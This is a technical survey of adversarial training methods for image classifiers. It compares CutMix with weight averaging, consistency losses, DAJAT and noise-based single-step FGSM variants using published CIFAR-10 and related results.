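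Any of these comparisons can favour the wrong augmentation if it relies on PGD accuracy alone. In Li and colleagues' tests on Wide ResNet-34-10, CutMix scored 60.1% under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts, against 59.6% for AROID. Under AutoAttack, AROID led by 55.9% to 53.3%, so the final choice between augmentations needs AutoAttack as well.

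## Combining augmentation with weight averaging, consistency losses or separate branches

Rice and colleagues found that Cutout and MixUp brought no gain over early stopping, but they evaluated the weights at each checkpoint without averaging them. An augmentation can help more if the rest of the procedure uses the variety it creates. Weight averaging does this by evaluating a running average of the network's weights. A consistency loss compares the network's predictions on two transformed versions of an image. DAJAT gives mild and strong transformations separate normalisation layers within one network.

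### One complete training step

The following step transforms a batch of images, attacks the transformed images with PGD, updates the weights and then updates their running average. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

```
Given:  weights θ, running average θ_avg, images x, labels y,
        budget ε, attack step size α, number of attack steps K,
        learning rate η, decay rate τ

1  x', y' = transform(x, y)          # new random draw for each image
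2  δ = random values between −ε and ε
3  repeat K times:
       g = gradient of L(θ, x' + δ, y') with respect to δ
       δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
       δ = clip(x' + δ, 0, 1) − x'   # keep colour values valid
4  θ = θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x' + δ, y') with respect to θ
5  θ_avg = τ · θ_avg + (1 − τ) · θ
```

θ_avg starts as a copy of θ. The attack and the update both use the latest weights θ, so the average does not affect training. Validation and testing use θ_avg, and the attacks there must target θ_avg too. For TRADES, line 3 maximises the difference between the outputs on x' and x' + δ, and line 4 uses the two-part TRADES loss.

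The running average moves slowly when τ is close to 1. Suppose one weight has an average of 0.500 and line 4 has just changed the weight itself to 0.600. With τ = 0.999, the new average is 0.999 × 0.500 + 0.001 × 0.600 = 0.5001. If the weight stayed at 0.600, the average would reach only 0.563 after 1,000 updates. The average mainly reflects the last 1/(1 − τ) updates, which is 1,000 for τ = 0.999 and about 133 for τ = 0.9925. With batches of 512 images, CIFAR-10 has just under 100 updates per epoch, so the average covers roughly ten epochs for τ = 0.999 and one and a half for τ = 0.9925.

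Weight averaging adds one simple operation per weight to each update and needs memory for a second copy of the network. A common variant, stochastic weight averaging, takes a plain mean of the weights from different points in training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work that used this variant against robust overfitting, together with distillation from one robust and one ordinary teacher.

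### CutMix with and without averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues asked why augmentation had failed in adversarial training and whether weight averaging could help. They trained with TRADES for 400 epochs, cut the learning rate to a tenth two thirds of the way through, and averaged the weights with a decay rate of τ = 0.999. For each setting they trained two models, chose checkpoints using 1,024 validation images, and reported the better model. Their final test combined the two Auto-PGD attacks with an attack that targeted each wrong class in turn. On their CutMix models, its results were within 0.11 points of AutoAttack's.

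The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 for a Wide ResNet-28-10 (36 million weights). The figure for CutMix without averaging is calculated from the gain the paper reports for a two-model ensemble.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 |
| Padding-and-cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | 5.0 |

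CutMix was about a point less robust than padding-and-cropping without weight averaging, in line with the earlier failures, but three points more robust with it. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.32% with padding-and-cropping to 86.09% with CutMix, although two other tables in the paper give 86.22% for the CutMix model.

Rebuffi and colleagues propose that weight averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady from one update to the next. Without averaging, robust accuracy fell after the learning rate dropped with padding-and-cropping and Cutout, but not with MixUp or CutMix. Averaging helped the first two least. With averaging, the CutMix model kept improving until the end of training, while the padding-and-cropping model slowly declined.

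The top row of the table does not fit this explanation. Training without augmentation overfits the most, yet averaging added 7.5 points there. Perhaps averaging also helps by removing much of the noise in individual checkpoints. In the experiments of Tack and colleagues, a network trained without augmentation stopped gaining robust accuracy after the first 5% of training. The learning rate is still high at that stage, and large updates make each checkpoint noisy. Averaging would reduce this noise whether or not robust accuracy later held steady.

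### Gains on larger and smaller networks

CutMix raised robust accuracy on all six networks in the comparison but lowered clean accuracy on the two narrow ones. All the models in this table use weight averaging.

| Network | Clean, padding-and-cropping | Clean, CutMix | Robust, padding-and-cropping | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
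| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

With CutMix, ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got a better trade-off by raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 5, which increased robust accuracy by six points and reduced clean accuracy by five. CutMix may therefore give ResNet-18 no benefit beyond what a larger TRADES weight would provide. On the wide networks, CutMix raised both accuracies, which changing the TRADES weight does not normally do.

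The wide networks have many more weights per layer, and apparently enough capacity to fit both the mixed and the ordinary images. Depth does not explain the difference between the two groups, since ResNet-34 has more layers than Wide ResNet-28-10 but lost clean accuracy. Among the wide networks, the robust gain did not increase steadily with capacity. It was 3.1 points with 36 million weights and 2.9 points with 267 million.

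The benefit on wide networks extended to other attacks and datasets. Under the ℓ2 budget of 128/255, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of Wide ResNet-28-10 from 72.56% to 76.12% and its clean accuracy from 88.60% to 91.35%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 28.75% to 30.50% and clean accuracy from 59.05% to 62.97%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 21.83% to 23.83%, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

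### Why CutMix beat MixUp and helped little on SVHN

With weight averaging, MixUp reached 55.62% robust accuracy on Wide ResNet-28-10, about a point above padding-and-cropping and two points below CutMix. MixUp worked best when most blends stayed close to one of the two original images, and stronger blending led to underfitting. Large changes to the image were not harmful in themselves, since Cutout and CutMix worked best with windows 20 pixels wide, which can cover 39% of the image.

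Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust training needs low-level features such as edges and textures. Pasting a patch of one image into another leaves these features intact on each side of the border, while blending two images superimposes their features everywhere. To test this, they trained with one colour or shape operation at a time. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points relative to the median operation, and reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by up to 4. When they removed these two operations and solarising from RandAugment, which applies random operations at a shared strength, robust accuracy rose from 55.46% to 56.51%. Adding this reduced set to CutMix gave 58.09%.

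But changing contrast or brightness also alters low-level statistics, and both operations scored slightly above the median. The experiment shows that a few severe operations are harmful, not that augmentations must preserve low-level features in general.

On SVHN, CutMix raised robust accuracy only from 56.83% to 57.32%. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the small gain to SVHN images containing several digits, of which only the middle one determines the label. CutMix mixes labels by area, so a patch that covers a quarter of the image gives 25% of the label to the other image's class, even if it lands on a neighbouring digit and leaves the middle one unchanged. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the 1.7-point rise in clean accuracy despite the supposedly misleading labels.

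### Does averaging work as an ensemble?

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and it can correct a mistake that only some of them make. Averaging weights would have the same effect if a network's output changed linearly with its weights, because then

f(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) = ½f(θ₁) + ½f(θ₂)

Rebuffi and colleagues justify this step by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. But local linearity usually describes how outputs respond to changes in the image, and their argument only works if it holds for changes in the weights. The support for this step therefore comes mostly from three experiments.

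The paper compares three snapshots from one CutMix run, with nearly equal robust accuracy, by checking which of the 10,000 test images each got wrong under attack. On average, a snapshot made 888 errors that neither of the others made. An ensemble could exploit this because, if two snapshots each withstand the strongest attacks made specifically for them, no permitted perturbation can fool either, and a majority vote of the three is still correct. The paper gives no matching count for padding-and-cropping, so the comparison shows useful disagreement under CutMix but not that CutMix increases it.

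In a comparison of two-model ensembles, two independently trained CutMix networks reached 56.35%, 3.8 points more than one alone. Two padding-and-cropping networks reached 55.69%, which the paper compares with 54.44% for a single one. However, the 54.44% comes from a weight-averaged network, while the single CutMix network was evidently not averaged. The padding-and-cropping ensemble gained 2.0 points over the unaveraged score of 53.66%, rather than the 1.3 points it gained over the averaged one. CutMix still benefited more from the ensemble, but by a smaller margin than in the paper's comparison.

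Averaging the weights of one CutMix run gave 57.50%, more than the ensemble of two runs, with half the computation in both training and testing. For padding-and-cropping, the ensemble did better than averaging. The ensembling explanation predicts this, because an ensemble of early-stopped models has no overfitted members, while a long running average includes some.

Changing the decay rate τ, which sets how far back the average reaches, tests the account more directly. With CutMix, every increase in τ improved robust accuracy. With padding-and-cropping, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925 and fell at higher values. A longer average adds variety, but it also adds overfitted weights if the network is deteriorating, so the best length should depend on the augmentation, as it did here. Flat minima could still explain the result, because a long average along a stable path could also end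 up near the centre of a flat region.

Research on ordinary training gives some support to the ensembling account. In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) model the end of training as random fluctuation of the weights around a point that pulls them back. They show that, for infinitely wide networks, averaging the weights while training on augmented data makes predictions respect the transformations more consistently than the performance gain alone would suggest. Their experiments on images and graphs agreed. However, their theory concerns symmetries such as rotations, which do not include CutMix, and they did not study adversarial training.

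The averaged weights can also be fed back into training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* resets the weights to their running average when a measurement shows that robustness is failing. Constantly pulling the weights towards the average, even with moderate strength, made training fail because it also undid useful updates.

### How much the CutMix result depends on the recipe

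Other researchers had more difficulty with CutMix. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, used it to train a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and attacked the network with GAMA, a strong gradient attack. Robust accuracy was 49.18% with Swish, the smooth alternative to ReLU that Rebuffi and colleagues had used, and 46.60% with ReLU. When weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was also applied to the normalisation layers, robust accuracy dropped to 36.36% and clean accuracy fell from 81.67% to 70.66%.

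The steady rise of the averaged CutMix model suggests that training time matters too. After 110 epochs on Wide ResNet-34-10, CutMix had 57.60% robust accuracy under forty-step PGD, only 0.7 points above TRADES, although its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher. Addepalli and colleagues also quote published results for SEAT, which averages weights over the training history. Adding CutMix to SEAT lowered AutoAttack accuracy on a ResNet-18 from 51.3% to 49.1% and raised it on Wide ResNet-34-10 only from 55.67% to 56.03%. CutMix with weight averaging therefore works well for wide networks and long schedules, but does not guarantee a gain in other settings.

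### Comparing predictions on two attacked versions

The consistency loss of Tack and colleagues starts from two random augmentations of the same image, T₁(x) and T₂(x). PGD attacks each one separately, which gives two perturbations δ₁ and δ₂. The training loss is

½ [L(T₁(x) + δ₁, y) + L(T₂(x) + δ₂, y)] + λ · JS(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the two attacked images. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart they are by comparing each with their mean m = (p₁ + p₂)/2:

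JS(p₁, p₂) = ½ KL(p₁, m) + ½ KL(p₂, m)

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't reflect some differences between predictions. Suppose the correct class is listed first, and the network gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for one attacked version and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for the other. The ordinary loss is 0.51 for both, but the divergence between them is 0.052 because they rank the wrong classes differently. Before comparing the predictions, Tack and colleagues divide the network's scores by a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example, this raises the divergence to 0.080.

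They argue that the wrong class an attack produces contains information about the image. In 77% of successful attacks, the network's answer was the most likely wrong class for the unattacked image. A cat that looks somewhat like a dog should still look more like a dog than a truck after a crop or colour change, and the loss encourages the network to preserve this ordering.

Comparing predictions on attacked versions was essential for improving robustness. On a PreAct ResNet-18 with AutoAugment, the final clean accuracy was 85.41% and the accuracy under hundred-step PGD was 55.18%. Comparing predictions on unattacked versions raised clean accuracy to 88.01% but lowered PGD accuracy to 53.11%. Comparing attacked versions raised both, to 86.45% and 56.38%. The temperature mattered much less, with PGD accuracies between 55.57% and 56.38% for values from 0.5 to 5.

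The consistency loss thus added 1.2 points under PGD to the 10.3 that AutoAugment alone had gained over standard training.

The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baselines use flips and padding-and-cropping, while the consistency models also use AutoAugment.

| Network and training | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, PGD | 47.63% | 40.43% | 83.43% | 84.57% |
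| PreAct ResNet-18, PGD with consistency | 49.05% | 48.57% | 85.25% | 86.45% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.32% | 46.32% | 82.13% | 82.87% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, TRADES with consistency | 49.01% | 47.68% | 83.55% | 83.63% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, PGD | 51.24% | 45.62% | 87.55% | 86.37% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, PGD with consistency | 54.08% | 52.36% | 89.93% | 89.82% |

With TRADES on PreAct ResNet-18, Tack and colleagues' loss lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points, although they write that it improved both the best and the final robust accuracy in every setting. The final accuracy of 47.68% was also lower than the 48.50% they obtained from TRADES just by delaying AutoAugment until epoch 100.

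With PGD training on the smaller network, the best checkpoint gained 1.4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Li and Spratling gained 0.9 points on the same architecture and attack from AutoAugment alone. Their baseline was slightly different, but the comparison suggests that the consistency loss contributes perhaps half a point. Tack and colleagues held out no validation images for choosing the checkpoint, which adds some uncertainty. The large improvement at the end of training is reliable, with robust accuracy of 48.87% ± 0.14 over five seeds against 40.71% ± 0.28 for the baseline.

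The method requires two attacks and two loss gradients per image, which doubles the computation per epoch. Training for 100 epochs instead of 200 offset this increase and lowered AutoAttack accuracy only from 48.57% to 48.50%. The method may also suit small datasets. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the network reached 41.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 34.7% for adversarial weight perturbation, which attacks the network's weights as well as its inputs.

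### Training mild and strong augmentations in separate branches

DAJAT, short for "Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training", addresses a conflict between variety and similarity to the test data. Addepalli and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of learning across different data sources:

test error ≤ error on augmented data + ½ · distance between augmented and test data + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any one network could achieve on both kinds of data. As in the bound of Bouyahia and colleagues, stronger augmentation involves a trade-off, in this case between the first two terms. A larger network can have a smaller λ. The bound motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works, because its terms are hard to measure for a deep network under attack.

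DAJAT trains on several versions of every image. One version has only padding-and-cropping and a possible flip, and the others also go through AutoAugment. All versions share nearly all of the network's weights but pass through different batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales a feature g using the feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ, then applies two learned numbers, a scale s and an offset b:

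s · (g − μ)/σ + b

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on mildly augmented images, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on AutoAugment images. Before the learned scale and offset are applied, normalisation turns a value of 4 into 2 in the mild branch and −0.5 in the strong branch. Each branch thus normalises the value relative to its own kind of image. The extra layers increase the number of weights by 0.05% during training. Only the mild branch remains at test time, because its images are closest to untransformed ones.

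With T strongly augmented versions, the loss is

average TRADES loss over the T + 1 versions + JS(predictions on the T + 1 versions)

JS here is the average KL divergence from each prediction to the mean prediction. It compares predictions on unattacked images, a comparison that reduced robustness in Tack and colleagues' experiment. But in DAJAT it raised clean accuracy by about a point and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The TRADES loss probably explains the difference, because it already ties each attacked prediction to its unattacked counterpart, so agreement between the unattacked predictions carries over to the attacked ones.

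To save computation, DAJAT uses two attack steps per version instead of ten, and raises the budget linearly from 0 to 8/255 during training. It also averages the weights and uses adversarial weight perturbation. The gradual increase in budget is important on wide networks. Wide ResNet-34-10 had a robust accuracy of 57.22% under GAMA with the full method, but 47.30% with a fixed budget.

Sharing one set of normalisation layers also reduced robust accuracy under GAMA, from 57.22% to 53.86% on Wide ResNet-34-10. On a ResNet-18 with three strongly augmented versions of each image, it fell from 51.81% to 43.57%, and to 4.20% when the JS term was also removed. Using the strong branch at test time lowered the wide network's clean accuracy from 88.90% to 76.17%, so the branches learn substantially different functions despite sharing almost all their weights.

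The strong augmentation's contribution to robustness is less clear. In one ablation on ResNet-18, combining a mild and a strong version gave 51.27% accuracy under the GAMA attack, against 49.88% for two mild versions. Another table in the same paper gives 51.30% for two mild versions, as much as with AutoAugment, with no explanation for the discrepancy. Clean accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher with the strong version in both comparisons, so that gain is better established.

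DAJAT is compared mainly with TRADES combined with adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging. In this comparison, DAJAT uses one mildly and two strongly augmented versions of each image. All models were trained for 110 epochs, and robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack. ImageNette contains larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clean, baseline | Clean, DAJAT | Robust, baseline | Robust, DAJAT |
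|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 85.99% | 49.67% | 51.48% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 85.10% | 88.90% | 55.87% | 56.96% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88% | 66.84% | 25.52% | 27.32% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 62.73% | 68.74% | 29.59% | 31.30% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 82.03% | 86.01% | 56.89% | 62.31% |

DAJAT improves clean accuracy by a large margin in every case. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, training the baseline for 200 epochs raised its robust accuracy to 51.45%, which matched the shorter DAJAT run. Its clean accuracy was still four points lower. The shorter run's advantage in robustness is therefore that it reaches the same level in about half the time. A longer DAJAT run with more attack steps reached 52.50% robust accuracy.

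An epoch of DAJAT takes slightly less time than an epoch of the baseline, because its three two-step attacks need six attack gradients per image instead of ten. On one GPU, the wide network took 1,381 seconds per epoch with DAJAT and 1,633 with the baseline. Using ten-step attacks on all three versions of each image would take about three times as long as the baseline.

DAJAT's advantage does not extend to attacks well beyond the training budget. Under AutoAttack at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 accuracy was 16.33% with DAJAT and 19.23% with the baseline. Wide ResNet-34-10 accuracy was 19.73% with DAJAT and 23.27% with the baseline.

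### Choosing among the three

The gains below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each measured against the method's own baseline. These baselines range from plain PGD training to TRADES with both weight averaging and weight perturbation, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Network | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix, with averaging in both models | ResNet-18 | +1.8 | −2.6 |
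| CutMix, with averaging in both models | Wide ResNet-28-10 | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Consistency loss with AutoAugment, PGD | PreAct ResNet-18 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Consistency loss with AutoAugment, PGD | Wide ResNet-34-10 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| DAJAT | ResNet-18 | +1.8 | +5.6 |
| DAJAT | Wide ResNet-34-10 | +1.1 | +3.8 |

Weight averaging is the natural method to try first because it adds very little computation and is compatible with the other methods. If the averaged model's robust validation accuracy declines late in training, a shorter averaging window or more varied augmentation may help. CutMix works well with weight averaging on a wide network trained for several hundred epochs, provided that each image shows one main object. If the results are poor, the activation function and weight decay need checking before ruling out CutMix.

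DAJAT has the best evidence of the three for small networks or datasets with few images per class, especially where clean accuracy matters. It is also the most complicated, and it needs to increase the perturbation budget gradually because its attack uses little compute.

The consistency loss is easier to add to existing PGD code, but its benefit beyond AutoAugment appears small, and it was unreliable with TRADES on a small network. It also does not combine directly with CutMix, because two independently mixed versions of an image have different labels, so their predictions should not agree. A tuned augmentation such as IDBH, with weight averaging and no additional loss, is therefore a useful control. When compared with the consistency loss, this control should train for twice as many epochs so that both use the same total computation.

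## Random noise in single-step adversarial training

DAJAT saves computation by cutting the attack to two steps, and training with a single FGSM step saves even more. Each image then needs two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. But a model trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose all its robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Random noise can prevent this, although the noise has to be wide enough for the perturbation budget and does not work on every dataset. Researchers disagree about why noise helps, and comparing the size of the perturbations that each method produces is a useful way to test their explanations.

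### How the collapse happens and how to catch it

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The single step worked well for more than 20 epochs, with the average PGD loss at most 5% above the FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had changed so that one large step no longer produced a harmful perturbation, although harmful perturbations still existed nearby.

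FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient points the same way throughout the allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within that range. It is 1 if the two directions agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated. During the collapse, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

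In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network and changed the length of the FGSM step at test time. A step of 6/255 caused few extra errors, but a step of only 2/255 caused many. The loss along the attack direction therefore rises and then falls before it reaches the training perturbation, and FGSM steps over the peak. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network does well only at certain perturbation sizes.

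The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a perturbation size of 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies fine-grained noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

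In robust overfitting, robust accuracy declines slowly and only on test images, whereas in a collapse, PGD accuracy is also lost on the training images. The warning signs of a collapse are PGD accuracy near zero and a sharp rise in FGSM accuracy, sometimes above clean accuracy.

The collapse often happens within a single epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch may come too late. Running ten-step PGD on one batch after every 50 updates adds about 10% to the gradient computations of single-step training. Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, a signal that needs less computation. It compares the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the finished adversarial example, almost all of which the weight update already computes. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign started to fall about 50 batches before PGD and FGSM accuracy visibly separated. Gradient alignment fell at the same time,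 but computing it requires an extra gradient.

Early stopping can save a checkpoint from before the collapse, but it does not ensure that the checkpoint is robust. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, early-stopped FGSM training reached 36.35% accuracy under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts, about nine percentage points lower than the same training with a random start.

### FGSM, random-start FGSM and N-FGSM

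Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed the random start in 2020, in *Fast Is Better than Free*. N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Make Some Noise*, uses wider noise and leaves out the clipping. One procedure covers plain FGSM and both variants:

1. For each colour value, draw noise η uniformly between −k and k.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image x + η, and add a step of size α in the direction of its sign.
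3. Clip the total change to the range from −ε to ε, or leave it as it is.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image.

Plain FGSM adds no noise (k = 0) and takes a step of ε. Random-start FGSM uses k = ε and normally a step of 1.25ε, then clips the result to the budget. N-FGSM uses k = 2ε and a step of ε, and does not clip to the budget.

If a colour value is 120, its gradient is positive and the budget is 8 levels, FGSM changes the value to 128. With a random start of +5, the value moves to 125, a step of 10 takes it to 135, and clipping brings it back to 128. N-FGSM might draw noise of +13 and end at 141, far outside the budget. It might also draw −13, which moves the value to 107 and then to 115, still below the original even though the gradient is positive. This happens whenever the noise is below −8, so about a quarter of the colour values end up on the wrong side of their originals.

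De Jorge and colleagues justify these perturbations, which look strange as attacks, by treating the noise as data augmentation. The noisy image becomes the new training image, and the attack has its own budget around it, just as it would after a crop or a rotation. Clipping around the original image would then undo part of the attack.

### How large the perturbations are

The mean squared change per colour value can be calculated exactly if the noise does not affect the gradient's sign and colour values have no upper or lower limit. For FGSM, it is ε² because every value moves by ε.

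For a random start with a step of ε, suppose that the gradient is positive. Half the time the noise is negative, and the value lands uniformly between 0 and ε, with a mean square of ε²/3. Otherwise the step overshoots and clipping leaves the change at ε. The average is

½ · ε²/3 + ½ · ε² = 0.67ε²

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, 62.5% of the perturbation values end at the limit. The rest are spread uniformly between 0.25ε and ε, and the average squared value is 0.79ε². The often-quoted figure of two thirds of ε² therefore applies to a smaller step than the one normally used.

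N-FGSM keeps all of the noise, so the mean squares of the noise and the step add. Uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε has a mean square of (2ε)²/3 = 1.33ε², and the step adds ε², for a total of 2.33ε². At a budget of 8/255, the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 12/255, and the largest possible change is 24/255.

The next table adds the average movement in the direction of the gradient's sign, calculated under the same assumptions.

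| Method | Noise | Step | Clipping | Mean square | Average movement along the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | no effect | 1.00ε² | 1.00ε |
| Random start, shorter step | ±ε | ε | yes | 0.67ε² | 0.75ε |
| Random start, usual step | ±ε | 1.25ε | yes | 0.79ε² | 0.86ε |
| Wide noise with clipping | ±2ε | ε | yes | 0.67ε² | 0.50ε |
| N-FGSM | ±2ε | ε | no | 2.33ε² | 1.00ε |

N-FGSM moves the image as far along the attack direction as plain FGSM does, and its perturbation is longer only because of the random noise. Clipping the perturbation, with noise of the same width, halves the movement along the attack direction. For a quarter of the colour values, the noise alone exceeds the limit in that direction, so the gradient step has no effect after clipping. Consistent with this, de Jorge and colleagues found in an experiment at 8/255 that clipping lowered robust accuracy, and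 lowered it more as the noise became wider.

### Variety, shorter steps or stronger noise

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the attacks more varied. FGSM changes every colour value by exactly ε, up or down, so all its perturbations lie at the corners of the allowed set. A random start also produces perturbations inside the set.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether the variety of perturbations matters by restricting ten-step PGD to the corners of the perturbation set. Training with the restricted attack gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so they concluded that variety is not what matters. The experiment shows that interior perturbations are unnecessary when the attack takes ten steps. It leaves open whether they help when the attack takes only one, because a multi-step attack can find loss maxima that FGSM overshoots.

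Their explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. A linear approximation to the loss is more accurate over a short distance, so a shorter step should be less likely to fail. If so, FGSM with a slightly smaller step should do equally well without randomness. At a budget of 8/255, a step of 7/255 gives a mean squared perturbation of 0.77ε², close to the 0.79ε² of the random start. With early stopping, the smaller step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step, so randomness is not essential at this budget.

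But N-FGSM contradicts the general claim about length, because its perturbations are longer than those of FGSM and training still remains stable. In a more detailed test, an ablation by de Jorge and colleagues varied the noise and the step on a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255, without clipping. The mean squares in this table are calculated from the settings, and robust accuracy is again measured under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts.

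| Noise | Step | Mean square | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ε | 1.00ε² | 0.00% |
| ±0.5ε | ε | 1.08ε² | 47.93% |
| ±0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.65ε² | 0.00% |
| ±ε | 1.25ε | 1.90ε² | 49.68% |
| ±ε | 1.5ε | 2.58ε² | 0.00% |
| ±2ε | 1.25ε | 2.90ε² | 49.77% |

The perturbation's length, measured from the original image, cannot alone explain the result, because runs ordered by length alternate between collapse and success. A longer step needs wider noise. The distance from the noisy image, where FGSM computes its gradient, does not explain the result either, because a step of ε fails without noise and succeeds with it.

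The underlying idea about linearity may still be right. At the end of training, the loss around a test image looked smooth after N-FGSM and heavily distorted after plain or random-start FGSM. Noise could cause this smoothness by training the network on gradients at many points around each image, which would favour a loss that changes steadily throughout that region. On this view, wide noise prevents curvature, whereas training with a shorter step can work despite it. The evidence is suggestive, but the smooth loss could be either a cause or a result of avoiding the collapse.

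The kind of noise seems to matter little. Gaussian noise gave 48.34%, compared with 48.12% for the default uniform noise with the same standard deviation. Noise without any attack improved robustness only at small budgets.

De Jorge and colleagues also tried multiplying each random-start perturbation by a random fraction between 0 and 1. This avoided the collapse at every budget they tested, but the model trained on much weaker attacks. On a Wide ResNet-28-10 at 8/255, it gave 39.37% robust accuracy, ten percentage points less than N-FGSM.

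### Accuracy and cost compared with GradAlign

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇_x L(x), ∇_x L(x + η))]

Here η is random noise within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way. Minimising it requires differentiating a gradient, which makes GradAlign about three times as slow as FGSM. N-FGSM is practically as fast as FGSM, since drawing random numbers takes very little time.

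The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. De Jorge and colleagues trained each network for 30 epochs, tested it at the perturbation budget used to train it, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Budget | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | GradAlign | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.77 / 67.11% | 89.69 / 66.12% | 88.44 / 67.09% | 88.76 / 67.13% | 88.34 / 68.29% |
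| 8/255 | 86.41 / 0.00% | 84.05 / 46.08% | 80.58 / 48.12% | 81.90 / 48.14% | 80.71 / 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 82.08 / 0.00% | 85.21 / 0.00% | 75.98 / 41.56% | 77.54 / 40.75% | 76.13 / 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 80.60 / 0.00% | 65.22 / 0.00% | 71.46 / 36.43% | 73.29 / 34.51% | 71.24 / 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 77.14 / 0.00% | 76.66 / 0.00% | 63.18 / 27.67% | 61.30 / 26.64% | 62.11 / 32.22% |

At 4/255 all five methods work, so the noise is unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and that the random start extended this only to 9/255, failing at 10/255. With a larger network, Wide ResNet-28-10, random-start training already collapsed at 8/255.

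N-FGSM and GradAlign perform almost equally at 8/255, where their robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.36% and 44.11% respectively. At 10/255 and 12/255, N-FGSM is one to two points more robust but has slightly lower clean accuracy, so its main advantage is speed. PGD overestimates the robustness of both methods at large budgets. At 16/255, the robust accuracy of N-FGSM was 27.67% under PGD but 19.00% under AutoAttack.

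The robustness gap between one-step and multi-step training grows with the perturbation budget. N-FGSM is 1.2 points less robust than ten-step PGD training at 4/255, 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 points at 16/255. On SVHN the gap is 8.3 points at 8/255. Two-step PGD training without extra noise also collapsed in some runs at 14/255 and 16/255, so adding a second step does not guarantee stable training.

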